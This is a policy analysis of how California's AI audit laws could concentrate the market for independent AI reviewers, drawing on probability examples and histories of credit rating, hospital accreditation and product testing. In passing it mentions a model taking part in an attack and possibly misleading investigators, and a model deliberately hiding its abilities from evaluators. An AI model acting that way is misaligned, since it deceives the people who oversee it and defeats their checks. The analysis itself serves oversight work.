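The enacted law is much less of a threat to Larkspur. Its evidence rule isn't limited to audits by IVOs, so Larkspur's audit could help a client as much as Alder's.

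The rule favours audits over other kinds of review. Mondaq tells developers that an audit under the law may give them some protection if they are sued, and tells investors to ask whether a company has commissioned a covered AI audit. It doesn't suggest asking whether anyone has tested what the company's models can do. If investors follow this advice, developers may spend less on testing for dangerous abilities and more on checking compliance. That would hurt every reviewer that specialises in evaluations, including Alder.

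Legal benefits matter less to a developer that wants to find its own problems before the public does. OpenAI signed agreements with four reviewers in November 2026, when hiring any of them brought almost no legal benefit.

### Access to developers

Every reviewer a company admits takes up staff time and increases the risk of a leak. If the law makes a developer admit one reviewer, the developer can admit Alder, turn Larkspur away, and point out that it has already had an official review.

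Anthropic's proposal for federal regulation would require developers to engage "at least one qualified independent evaluator", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). That is meant as a minimum, but a company that dislikes scrutiny would probably engage only one.

The first reviewer inside a lab also gains an advantage that has little to do with quality. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that rotating evaluators reduces continuity, because new ones have to learn the developer's systems. After a year inside a lab, Alder could work faster than Larkspur even if Larkspur had better researchers. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that Newsom, in his September order, asked experts to consider putting IVOs on site at frontier labs. If California does this, the first IVOs placed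 there may be hard to replace.

For now, California's laws don't favour Alder on access, because they don't give any reviewer a right of entry. Larkspur also doesn't need the developer's cooperation to test a model whose weights are public. Losing access would most affect its work on internal models and monitoring.

### Work that the law reserves

The ban in AB 1405 is the only part of the two laws that stops anyone from working. It should exclude few serious auditors, because any number can register and the ban doesn't apply to most evaluations.

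Because the fee is annual, it could still drive out occasional auditors. Suppose GovOps charges every auditor $100,000 a year. An accounting firm that does 50 covered audits a year would pay $2,000 per audit, while Larkspur, which does two, would pay $50,000. A university group that does one every few years would probably stop. GovOps could avoid this by charging a percentage of each auditor's income from covered audits.

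Every new state law that requires safety controls will expand the work that only registered auditors may do, even if AB 1405 does not change. For example, if California required developers to monitor their agents, an audit of that monitoring would become a covered AI audit.

The state's November report recommends requiring a licence to carry out compulsory reviews. This would restrict competition much more than an open register, which does little harm. If only Alder held a licence, it would have a monopoly on those reviews.

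### Official methods

Official recognition can also make reviewers more alike without putting any of them out of business. Developers prepare for the tests that count officially, and clients ask other reviewers to run them too. Larkspur might then drop an unusual test that no client wants to pay for. New York's bias audit law had a similar effect on Eticas, which adapted its broader method to the minimum the law required.

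SB 813 guards against this better than most such laws could, because applicants propose their own metrics and methods. Alder and Larkspur could both become IVOs while testing for deception in completely different ways. But under the text on GovBuddy, GovOps must consult existing IVOs, as appropriate, on its duties, including revising the criteria for new ones. Alder could therefore advise GovOps on what Larkspur must show, and even if Alder were honest, it would probably think its own methods were the best.

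The authority can remedy this by specifying what a review must establish and letting reviewers choose how to establish it. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter that warns of a licensing bottleneck, recommends this approach for the FRONTIER Act.

Reviewers can also share blind spots because they share tools. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in used GPT-5.6 Sol to review about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. If every reviewer used the same model to read the evidence, hiring more reviewers would help less than it seems.

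### Grants and staff

Official status is a sign of influence, which attracts donors and job applicants. A foundation might decide that Alder's work is enough and stop funding Larkspur. Larkspur has only 15 staff, so losing its two best biologists to Alder could end its work on toxins.

Reviewers also need computing power. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 of credits, which OpenAI provided for free. Few small nonprofits could pay that themselves, and developers might offer free credits only to reviewers with official status.

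Neither California law gives reviewers grants, so public money won't concentrate on Alder. Private donors might even fund work that official reviewers neglect. It's too early to tell, because GovOps hasn't designated anyone yet. Training more people would make Alder's hiring less damaging, but it would take years.

### How recognition can enlarge the field

Crowding out would matter less if the total amount of review grew. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" in a 2025 letter that the Assembly committee quotes. They were exaggerating, but a small field has more to gain from new demand than a large one.

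Compulsory review is the most direct way to create demand. Illinois now requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo annual audits. Suppose five developers spend a total of $3 million a year on voluntary evaluations, and a law then makes each buy a $1 million audit. If they cut their voluntary spending by a third, total spending rises to $7 million. But Larkspur may be worse off, because the market for voluntary evaluations has shrunk to $2 million. Legislators should therefore look at each kind of review separately when judging whether a law has helped the field.

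A law can also protect access. Illinois gives auditors access to all materials they reasonably need, so they don't have to soften their findings to see the records. More organisations can therefore do serious work, though the developer still chooses which one to hire.

Recognition can also make it easier to prove competence. Without recognition, every new client has to investigate Larkspur from scratch. An IVO designation could replace much of that investigation, which would help Larkspur more than METR, since METR is already well known. Registration under AB 1405 wouldn't help much because GovOps doesn't check auditors' claims.

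SB 813 also lowers costs by letting organisations reuse suitable reports from elsewhere. Mondaq expects significant savings for organisations that have already paid for rigorous outside audits, though someone must still check where the old report falls short of California's requirements.

California's laws probably won't drive out many reviewers or create much work for new ones, because they don't require developers to hire a reviewer. The risk of crowding out other reviewers would rise sharply if the Legislature made IVO review compulsory while Alder was the only IVO. The Legislature should increase the number of IVOs first. Anthropic's proposal would help, because it includes money and other support for organisations that want to become evaluators.

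### One strong reviewer or two weaker ones

The value of a second reviewer depends on how different it is from the first. A simple example with invented numbers makes this clearer.

Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each reviewer finds it with probability *p*. With probability *c*, two reviewers share the same blind spots, so the second finds the flaw only if the first does. Otherwise they work independently. The chance that both miss it is:

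*c*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)²

If *p* is 0.6, a single reviewer misses the flaw 40% of the time, and two independent reviewers both miss it 40% of 40% of the time, or 16%. If *c* is 0.5, two reviewers both miss it 28% of the time, halfway between 16% and 40%.

Now suppose Alder's official status gets it better access, which raises its *p* to 0.8. For the last two rows of the table, assume that a second reviewer that shares Alder's blind spots finds nothing that Alder misses.

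| Who reviews the model | Chance of sharing blind spots (*c*) | Chance that nobody finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reviewer | – | 40% |
| Two ordinary reviewers | 0 | 16% |
| Two ordinary reviewers | 0.5 | 28% |
| Alder alone, with better access | – | 20% |
| Alder and one ordinary reviewer | 0.5 | 14% |
| Alder and a second reviewer with equal access | 0.5 | 12% |

Two ordinary reviewers do better than Alder only if *c* is below about 0.17. That seems unlikely in a field where people read the same papers, use the same AI tools and often come from the same companies. If the state had to choose between the two arrangements, a single reviewer with excellent access might well be the better choice.

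But the state can give Alder better access without getting rid of Larkspur. Even if they share blind spots half the time, adding Larkspur reduces the chance of missing the flaw from 20% to 14%. Uniform methods are also dangerous in this example. If two ordinary reviewers both stay in business but move from fully independent methods to half-shared ones, the chance that both miss the flaw rises from 16% to 28%.

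The example leaves out false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of safe models, two independent reviewers will raise at least one false alarm on 19% of them. Developers might start ignoring warnings or needlessly delay useful products.

It also leaves out what developers do with the findings. Suppose there are 100 flaws. Alder finds 80, and the developer fixes 90% of them because the report is official. Two independent ordinary reviewers together find 84, but the developer fixes only half of those. Alder's review then leads to 72 repairs, and the other two reviews lead to 42. An official reviewer could therefore do more good even if it found fewer flaws.

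A second review also costs money, and if a developer splits one budget between two reviewers, each may have too little time and a lower *p*. Every available method may miss some flaws, such as a model deliberately hiding its abilities, however many reviewers try.

### What economic models predict

Economists have studied markets in which sellers know the quality of their products, buyers don't, and certifiers can test it. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) assumes that a certifier tests perfectly, sets its own fee and announces in advance how much it will reveal. Buyers understand these rules and expect any product without a certificate to be poor.

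In this model, a certifier with no competitors does best by revealing almost nothing. Sellers pay anyway, because buyers would take the lack of a certificate as a sign of poor quality. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

If customers came to expect an IVO's approval, Alder could similarly sell a certificate that gave them very little information. SB 813 doesn't require IVOs to publish their findings. Such a requirement could fix this problem even if Alder remained the only IVO. Competition alone might not, because developers may prefer a lenient reviewer to an informative one.

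The model also assumes perfect tests, which AI reviewers don't have. This makes an uninformative certificate an even bigger problem, because the certifier may not know the truth either.

*Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), by Carolyn Fischer and Thomas Lyon, examines certifiers that operate side by side. Consumers want green products but can't tell which ones are green. An environmental group offers one label to protect the environment, and the industry offers another to make money. Both apply their own standards without error.

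Fischer and Lyon found that the environment can be worse off with both labels than with the group's label alone, because some companies that would have met the group's standard may settle for an easier one. But a second label can also do good if it attracts companies that would otherwise have done nothing.

The same thing could happen with official and unofficial reviewers, although neither label in the model belongs to the state. If Alder's review is easier to pass than Larkspur's and developers get the same credit for either, they will drop Larkspur. An official review works better as a minimum that everyone must meet, with tougher voluntary reviews on top. The June 2026 version of SB 813 came close to this with its minimum and advanced standards, though developers would still have been free to skip both.

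### Legal protection for unofficial researchers

Many useful researchers will never want to be IVOs. A doctoral student who finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards needs to know that the developer won't sue her or close her account, but she doesn't need a designation.

Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies' terms of service often forbid this kind of research. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes a 2024 study of seven leading developers, none of which offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. Some companies suspended people who reported flaws.

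Shayne Longpre says in the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* that researchers without connections to the top labs fear losing their accounts or their chances of a job there. Explicit permission came only through the companies' own access programmes, so the companies decided who could work safely. Giving some reviewers official status could make this worse if developers start treating them as the only legitimate ones.

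A safe harbour would protect people who test AI systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates called for one in an open letter in March 2024. The idea comes from ordinary software security, where companies often promise not to take legal action against people who report flaws responsibly. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop.

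The department's policy helps, but it doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing her account. It also concerns security research, so it may not protect someone who studies whether a model lies to its users.

In January, the security company HackerOne (2026) launched a voluntary framework that companies can use to authorise good-faith AI testing and protect the testers. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can decline to adopt it.

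Another option is to put a safe harbour in each evaluation contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests protecting evaluators who follow the agreed methods and stay within the agreed scope, but notes that this could make contracts more expensive to negotiate. This protection would help Larkspur when it works for a developer, but not the student, who has no contract.

A law could protect both, but neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 does. A good safe harbour would cover tests of public systems, give developers a fixed period to fix dangerous flaws before publication, and stop them from closing testers' accounts in retaliation. It would have to exclude people who steal users' data or publish instructions for a weapon. It shouldn't require official status, because that would leave out most of the people who need it.

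Counting the flaws a typical outsider finds would understate the value of this protection. Bommasani and colleagues note that thousands of people are willing to test AI, far more than any company employs, and that these people come from more varied backgrounds. Outsiders are therefore less likely to share the official reviewers' blind spots. The same flaw often appears in several companies' models, so one outsider's discovery can help many developers.

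### Keeping room for more than one reviewer

The most obvious safeguard is to recognise several bodies. SB 813 allows this, because GovOps can designate every body that meets its criteria. But the law doesn't set a minimum number, so Alder could remain the only IVO for years.

IVOs have different skills, so counting them wouldn't be enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology says in its guidelines that AI assessment needs experts in fields ranging from privacy and mental health to cybersecurity and physical safety, Jefferson Public Radio reports. California could have five IVOs and still have only one that understood biological weapons. Before the Legislature makes any kind of review compulsory, it should require at least two or three IVOs capable of reviewing the risk in question.

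Equal access is harder to arrange. The researchers who signed the September letter on evaluators' conditions also want developers to admit several evaluation groups on equal terms. That makes sense for two or three trusted groups, but no developer could safely do it for everyone who asked. A reasonable rule would require a developer that gives an IVO a special version of a model to offer the same version to other reviewers that meet the same security requirements. The developer could limit the number of places as long as it didn't give them all to one organisation.

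Amuse on X also wants developers to be able to take evidence from one reviewer to another, so that changing reviewers doesn't mean repeating a year of work. This would make Alder easier to replace. But if Larkspur relied on Alder's conclusions, it could repeat Alder's mistakes. Larkspur should receive the records and test results but judge them for itself.

The newsletter's other proposals are cheap and would help newcomers. Congress could require reviewers to publish their waiting times and authorities to give written reasons whenever they reject an applicant. If GovOps rejected Larkspur, Larkspur would then know what to improve, and a court could tell whether the decision was fair.

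SB 813 requires GovOps to review its criteria regularly but doesn't require it to study the market. The FRONTIER Act would require an annual federal study, which Amuse on X considers useful but late, because the market may already be concentrated by the time a report comes out. California could start studying the market before it designates the first IVO, by recording how many reviewers are active, how much work the largest one does, and how many developers use more than one.

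It could also measure whether reviewers really differ. Suppose researchers plant 100 known flaws in test systems, and two reviewers each find 60. If their results are independent, about 36 flaws should appear on both lists. If 48 do, the formula gives *c* = 0.5. GovOps would then have a good reason to look for a third reviewer with different methods, even if the first two were excellent.

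## What happened in credit rating, hospital accreditation and product testing

Alder and Larkspur are invented, but in at least three industries the US government has given special status to one or a few private reviewers and later let competitors qualify for that status. Years afterwards, the original reviewers were still far ahead of the newcomers.

### Credit ratings and an undefined phrase

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. In 1975 the SEC began using ratings in a rule on how much capital brokers must keep to absorb losses. A broker could keep less against a bond with a good rating. To prevent brokers from relying on anyone's ratings, the SEC counted only those from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". The first three it accepted were Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch.

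The SEC did not define the phrase. An agency that wanted the status asked SEC staff for a letter, and staff mainly considered whether big investors already relied on its ratings. Newcomers found that hard to show, because investors had less use for ratings that didn't count under the rules. Other federal and state rules borrowed the phrase, which made the status more valuable. The SEC recognised four more agencies between 1982 and the early 1990s, but by the end of 2000 all four had become part of Fitch through mergers, leaving the original three.

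Moody's had been rating bonds since 1909, and it and S&P already led the market in 1975, so the SEC didn't make these companies big. It also didn't arrange the mergers, but it made it hard for anyone to replace the agencies that disappeared.

Congress replaced the letters with a registration system in the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006. An applicant needs large investors to certify its ratings. The SEC must register any applicant that meets the legal requirements, unless the applicant lacks the money or management to do the job properly or has done something that would justify suspending it. Ten agencies were registered at the end of 2024 (SEC staff report, 2025). Registration is voluntary, and unregistered agencies may still issue ratings. The SEC examines each registered agency every year but is legally barred from regulating its methods, and SEC staff warn that registration is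 not a "seal of approval". California will attach a similar warning to its register of AI auditors.

Opening the register barely reduced the three largest agencies' share of ratings. According to SEC figures in Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication, they had 98.8% of all outstanding ratings at the end of 2007 and 96.5% at the end of 2012. The smaller agencies' combined share nearly tripled over those five years, from 1.2% to 3.5%, but remained small. Later SEC counts have put the three largest at around 95%.

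Those figures understate the newcomers' progress because they include ratings of bonds that governments issued many years ago. Kroll, which entered the market in 2010, was the top rater of mortgage-backed securities in 2025, according to *Kroll Stays Ahead in MBS, Fitch Gains Ground in ABS* (Bancroft, 2026). SEC staff report that small and medium-sized agencies also issue more than 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments. These ratings go only to the borrower and selected investors. Most come from Kroll and another small agency, Egan-Jones, both of which got their official status under the 2006 law.

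Official status still matters a great deal in the market where the newcomers have done especially well, because insurers use these private ratings to calculate the capital their regulators require them to hold. This is probably the best evidence in the credit rating case that opening official status to more firms can help competitors.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, and the SEC took them out of the 1975 capital rule at the end of 2013. The big three rating agencies' market share hardly changed, which suggests that those rules were not the main reason they dominated the market.

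The test is imperfect because insurance regulators still use ratings and private investors' own rules already named the big agencies. Open Banker, which publishes opinion pieces on finance, points out that mutual funds, pension plans and insurers often require a bond to have a rating from S&P or Moody's. A smaller agency's rating doesn't meet that requirement, even if the agency is registered with the SEC. Some bond indexes have similar rules, including the iBoxx index, which S&P owns. Congress could tell federal agencies to change their rules, but it didn't change these private rules.

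The big three credit rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, when they had few competitors. Having more agencies has not guaranteed careful work either. In 2013 SEC examiners found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, Carrier Management reported. They also found that four smaller agencies had failed to keep their analysts separate from their business staff. Newer agencies are strongest in private ratings, and the Bank for International Settlements has since warned that ratings of private loans may be "systemically" inflated, according to a Financial Times headline in a file published by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator.

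### Hospitals and the Joint Commission

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays only hospitals that meet certain conditions. When Congress created it in 1965, few officials could inspect thousands of hospitals. The Joint Commission, a nonprofit founded by medical and hospital associations in 1951, was already doing so. The law therefore treated hospitals the commission had accredited as meeting most of Medicare's conditions. Hospitals could choose inspection by a state agency instead.

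The law named the Joint Commission as an accreditor of hospitals for Medicare, so the commission never had to apply for the role and Medicare officials could not take it away. The American Osteopathic Association also accredited hospitals for Medicare, but far fewer.

In 2004 the GAO reported on a sample of hospitals that the Joint Commission had accredited and state inspectors had rechecked. At most of the hospitals where the inspectors found serious deficiencies, the commission had missed them. The GAO asked Congress to give Medicare officials more authority over the commission. A 2008 law ended the commission's exemption from needing Medicare's approval, and since July 2010 it has had to seek that approval like any other accreditor.

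The Joint Commission's competitors arrived quickly. Medicare approved DNV, part of a Norwegian company best known for inspecting ships, in September 2008, and the Center for Improvement in Healthcare Quality in 2013. Four organisations now accredit general hospitals for Medicare. But in data from 2014 to 2017, the Joint Commission still had 2,847 of the 3,337 accredited hospitals, or 85%. Some of the other 490 belonged to the older osteopathic programme, so the newcomers' share was smaller than 15%.

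Unlike the Joint Commission, which usually visits hospitals every three years, DNV visits every year and requires hospitals to meet an international standard for quality management. By 2025, DNV accredited 367 US hospitals, according to *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026). The Joint Commission accredited about 70% of US hospitals by then.

Prices and habit may explain the commission's lead just as well as its old status does. A hospital that has spent years preparing for one accreditor's visits would have to retrain its staff to switch.

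### Did accredited hospitals have better results?

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, BMJ, 2018) compared accredited hospitals with those that state agencies inspected. It covered 4,400 hospitals and about 4.2 million Medicare admissions in 2014, for 15 common medical conditions and six kinds of surgery. It adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and other illnesses, and for hospital features such as size, ownership and whether the hospital taught medical students. It also compared hospitals within the same region.

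| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Died within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmitted within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, which is a little strong. Accredited hospitals had four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients with medical conditions (95% confidence interval one to eight), a difference that would matter a lot if it were real. The P value was 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.0125 the researchers had set because they were testing four outcomes. The lower readmission rate for medical conditions did meet the stricter threshold.

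It's hard to know how much of this is due to accreditation, because hospitals choose who inspects them. State-inspected hospitals made up almost a quarter of the sample but had only 4% of the admissions. They were more often small, rural and without an intensive care unit. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, said that big, wealthy hospitals were more likely to use the Joint Commission (Advisory Board (2018)). If the adjustments missed some of that advantage, the true effect of accreditation is even smaller than it looks.

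The study found that older patients did about equally well in hospitals reviewed privately and hospitals reviewed by government. It can't show whether inspection itself works, because every hospital in it had some kind of official review. The comparison is useful for legislators choosing between IVOs and a government agency, though inspecting a hospital has little in common with testing a frontier model.

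Defenders of accreditation dispute the choice of outcomes. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, argues that researchers should measure the things accreditation is designed to improve. By Pellegrini's count, only about 20% of published studies had neutral, mixed or negative results. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, took a similar approach. They checked whether hospitals gave recommended treatments, and found that accredited hospitals did better on 13 of 16 measures in 2008. But most of these researchers worked for the Joint Commission, which had long told hospitals to concentrate on such measures, and hospitals can improve on them without saving more patients.

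The wider evidence is more favourable to accreditation than the BMJ study. A 2021 review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 15 studies that linked accreditation to better results for patients, five that found no effect, and none that found overall harm. Several of the positive studies compared hospitals by how closely they complied with an accreditor's standards. Well-run hospitals probably find compliance easier, so those studies may overstate the effect of accreditation.

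Comparing hospitals that use different accreditors is a better way to judge whether having several helps, because the evidence above doesn't address that question. Lam and colleagues found that 10.1% of medical patients at Joint Commission hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.3% at hospitals with other accreditors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Kayfes compared 946 large Joint Commission hospitals with 97 large DNV hospitals on 24 measures and found a significant difference on only one: the Joint Commission hospitals had fewer deaths from heart failure. With 24 tests at the 5% level, about one significant difference would be expected by chance alone.

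These results give little evidence that new accreditors win clients by being lax, or that competition makes hospitals safer. But both studies covered only one period, and Kayfes did not adjust for differences between the hospitals. A proper test would follow the same hospitals from before 2008 until well after.

### Underwriters Laboratories and the two-name rule

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has tested electrical products since 1894, originally for insurers worried about fires. Its mark was familiar long before Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970. OSHA's early rules let employers use certain equipment only if a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" had approved it, and they often named UL and another laboratory, Factory Mutual. OSHA later found 23 such provisions, 13 of which mentioned no other laboratory.

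MET, a small laboratory in Baltimore, applied for the same status in 1974. OSHA had published an application procedure the year before but never put it into practice. In Compliance Magazine's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), a trade history openly favorable to MET, describes the laboratory's long campaign. The Federal Trade Commission complained to OSHA in 1976 and 1977. MET sued in 1982. OSHA agreed to change its rules and admitted that it had created a "duopoly", but it missed its deadline. MET sued again in 1987. A federal judge then gave OSHA 120 days, and OSHA issued the new rule in April 1988.

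In the rule published in the Federal Register (1988), OSHA estimated that its requirements affected $70 million to $100 million of testing a year. UL received $50 million of that, or between half and 71%, and Factory Mutual $5 million. But OSHA's requirements covered only about a tenth of the products that laboratories tested for safety, by value. Building codes and insurers also required testing, often of the same products, so UL would have been the leading laboratory without OSHA's help.

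OSHA considered letting laboratories declare themselves qualified but decided against it because incompetent laboratories might do so, and employers would have no way to tell. OSHA staff visit each applicant and review its methods, and the public can comment before OSHA decides. Recognition covers only specified equipment, so a laboratory might be able to approve fuel cans but not electrical wiring. Laboratories normally have to use established test standards. These checks make OSHA's recognition much closer to accreditation than the SEC's registration or California's register of AI auditors is.

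### Too big to turn down

OSHA initially recognised UL and Factory Mutual for five years without requiring them to apply. It feared that employers would have trouble finding approved equipment while it processed the two organisations' applications.

According to In Compliance Magazine, this let UL adopt a new test standard immediately, while MET might wait months or years for OSHA's approval. UL could also open laboratories abroad, while MET's recognition covered only its Baltimore site. When the five years ended in 1993, OSHA let the arrangement continue, and MET sued a third time. The judge agreed that OSHA was prolonging the advantage it had promised to remove, and in February 1995 ordered the agency to finish reviewing UL and Factory Mutual.

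By then OSHA's lead auditor had reported that some UL programmes, which let manufacturers do part of the testing, appeared to go beyond what OSHA allowed. Suspending UL would have disrupted a large part of the electrical industry, and OSHA had no proof that the programmes endangered anyone. In March 1995 OSHA issued a new interpretation of its rules that allowed most of what UL was doing, and in June it formally recognised UL. OSHA had in effect adapted its rules to suit its largest reviewer, although the new interpretation gave MET and every other laboratory the same freedom.

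OSHA recognized more than ten laboratories by 1995 and more than 15 by 2017, and it recognizes about 20 today. It had expected between 25 and 50 to apply. In 1995 UL still had at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances and similar equipment, and over 90% for components. OSHA's 1988 figure for UL's share covered a different set of tests, so these figures don't show that the share had risen.

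*In Compliance Magazine* reported that customers got lower prices, shorter waits and the chance to compare quotes. MET's certification staff grew from one person to 25 by 1992. The effect on safety is unknown. OSHA thought the old system had already produced safe equipment and acknowledged that it had no figures showing the rule would bring net benefits.

### Did official status create the concentration?

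| | Credit ratings | Hospital accreditation | Product testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the status | SEC rule, 1975 | Medicare law, 1965 | OSHA rules, early 1970s |
| What opened it | Law of 2006 | Law of 2008 | OSHA rule of 1988 |
| Reviewers with the status before | Three in 2000, five by 2006 | The Joint Commission and one much smaller body | Two |
| Reviewers with it later | Ten (end of 2024) | Four | About 20 |
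| Leaders' share before | 98.8% of outstanding ratings (top three, 2007) | Nearly all accredited hospitals | 50–71% of testing affected by OSHA rules (UL, 1980s) |
| Leaders' share later | 96.5% (2012), then around 95% | 85% of accredited hospitals (2014–17) | At least 80% of electrical equipment certification (UL, 1995) |

The government chose reviewers that were already well known, so official status mostly confirmed a lead that they had earned elsewhere. The Joint Commission, for example, received special status in 1965 largely because it already had most of the market. An observer who saw only that it had both could easily overstate how much the status mattered.

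Official status still protected the leaders. The clearest example is MET, which waited 15 years because OSHA failed to process its application, and so was kept out of work it was later found competent to do. In credit rating, the SEC preferred agencies that investors already used, which made it hard for a new one to become established. But mergers did as much as the SEC to reduce the number of agencies.

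Opening the status to other reviewers let competitors in, but the markets stayed concentrated. Size, reputation and the cost of switching all favour an established reviewer, regardless of the law. The newcomers did best where customers had a practical reason to try them. Private ratings are a fairly new and fast-growing market, and insurers can use a newcomer's rating to meet their capital rules. An electrical manufacturer that was losing sales while it waited for UL had a good reason to try MET.

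It's much less clear that having more reviewers improved review. Product testing became faster and cheaper. Hospital patients did about equally well whichever accreditor their hospital chose. In credit rating, new agencies added choice, but SEC examiners found some of the same faults in them as in the old ones. The evidence doesn't show that one reviewer would have been better, either. A second reviewer can be valuable because it catches an occasional disaster, and comparing average results could easily miss that benefit.

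### What three cases can tell us about AI

Three cases can show that something happens, but not how often. They are also not a random sample. Each became well known partly because competitors or legislators complained about the concentration, so industries where official status caused no trouble are missing. There is also no otherwise identical industry, in which the government never favoured particular organisations, to compare them with.

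Official status could matter more in frontier AI than in these fields. When OSHA opened its system, it could draw on about 2,500 independent testing laboratories, most of them very small. The United States has thousands of hospitals, so DNV could build a business by winning a few at a time. There are only about half a dozen leading AI developers. If they all used the same reviewer, a competitor that persuaded one to switch would gain about a sixth of the market at once, but it might have no business if none switched.

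Law could also account for more of the demand for AI safety reviews than it did for product testing. UL had customers who needed its mark to satisfy insurers and building inspectors. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the compulsory IVO reviews would exist only because of the law, and only licensed bodies could do them. The insurers' market for private ratings may therefore be a better guide to AI review than credit rating as a whole. In that market, access to official status seems to have helped new agencies a great deal.

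The hospital studies are a weaker guide. Researchers could count deaths among millions of patients and still disagree about what accreditation achieves, and nobody will have data like that on catastrophes caused by AI. Legislators shouldn't expect the market to reveal which IVOs are good, or wait for proof that a second IVO has made AI safer.

These histories support some modest advice on drafting the law. Naming a reviewer in a statute or regulation is a mistake, because removing the Joint Commission's privilege took 43 years and removing UL's took about 17. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act avoid this by letting any qualified body apply. An authority should also hold established reviewers to the same rules as new ones from the start. GovOps would repeat OSHA's treatment of UL if it designated METR automatically because METR is well known in the field, while Larkspur spent a year on its application.

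If a private insurer covered only AI developers that Alder had reviewed, Alder would have a privilege that GovOps never granted and could not withdraw, even if California designated ten more IVOs. GovOps could discourage this by publishing a list of which IVOs are competent to review which risks, so that insurers could accept a review from any IVO on the list.

OSHA's trouble with UL may be the most useful warning. If California made review compulsory while Alder had most of the clients, GovOps might be unable to suspend Alder, even after finding serious faults in its work, without halting reviews across the industry. GovOps should require every large IVO to have a plan for transferring its records and clients to another IVO, and should make sure there is another IVO to take them.

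## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

If GovOps had to suspend Alder, a second IVO could take over Alder's clients. But a developer that found Alder too strict could also switch to the second IVO. Reviewer shopping means choosing the reviewer most likely to give a favourable result, and it can do harm even if every reviewer is honest.

### How a developer shops

Suppose a developer wants a favorable report on whether its new model could help someone make a toxin. Alder, Larkspur and a third IVO, Rowan, all do this kind of review.

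1. The developer reads their past reports and asks each about its methods. It learns that Larkspur uses a test the model would probably fail.
2. The developer hires Rowan. Or it hires two of them and ends one contract when the draft looks bad.
3. It publishes the clean report. Customers see an IVO's name on it and never learn about the others.
4. Larkspur loses business, works out why, and drops the test.

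Larkspur's retreat does the most lasting damage, because all its later clients get a weaker review, including those that never shopped around.

Shopping for a reviewer can work even when reviewers make only honest mistakes. In the earlier example, each reviewer had a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw. The table shows how often the public would not hear about the flaw if the reviewers worked independently.

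| Reviewers hired | If the developer must publish every report | If it may publish only the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 64% |
| 3 | 6% | 78% |

A developer that can hide reports needs only one reviewer to miss the flaw. If two reviewers each have an independent 60% chance of catching it, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. A sponsor likewise needs only one ethics board's approval, and one of the three boards GAO tested approved a fictitious surgical gel.

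Adding reviewers can therefore make the public worse informed. California's laws let developers withhold unfavorable reports. The FRONTIER Act would not, though developers could still choose a lenient IVO. A cheap safeguard would be to have developers register every review on a public list before it starts, much as medical researchers register clinical trials.

### Bond ratings and car inspections

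Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate those bonds. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the credit rating business, in which sellers could effectively shop for ratings before the 2008 crisis.

*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) studies what happened when Fitch became a serious competitor to S&P and Moody's in rating corporate bonds. All three already had official status, but Fitch was a distant third until it grew rapidly from the late 1990s. It grew much more in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare S&P's and Moody's ratings across industries and years.

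Where Fitch gained market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely correlated with bond yields (the returns investors demanded) and worse at predicting which companies would default. If ratings had risen only because the companies had become safer, they should have predicted defaults as well as before.

But Fitch didn't enter industries at random. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for hidden differences between industries. The original finding also isn't direct evidence of shopping, because large American bond issuers usually bought ratings from both S&P and Moody's. It suggests only that competition may make reviewers more lenient.

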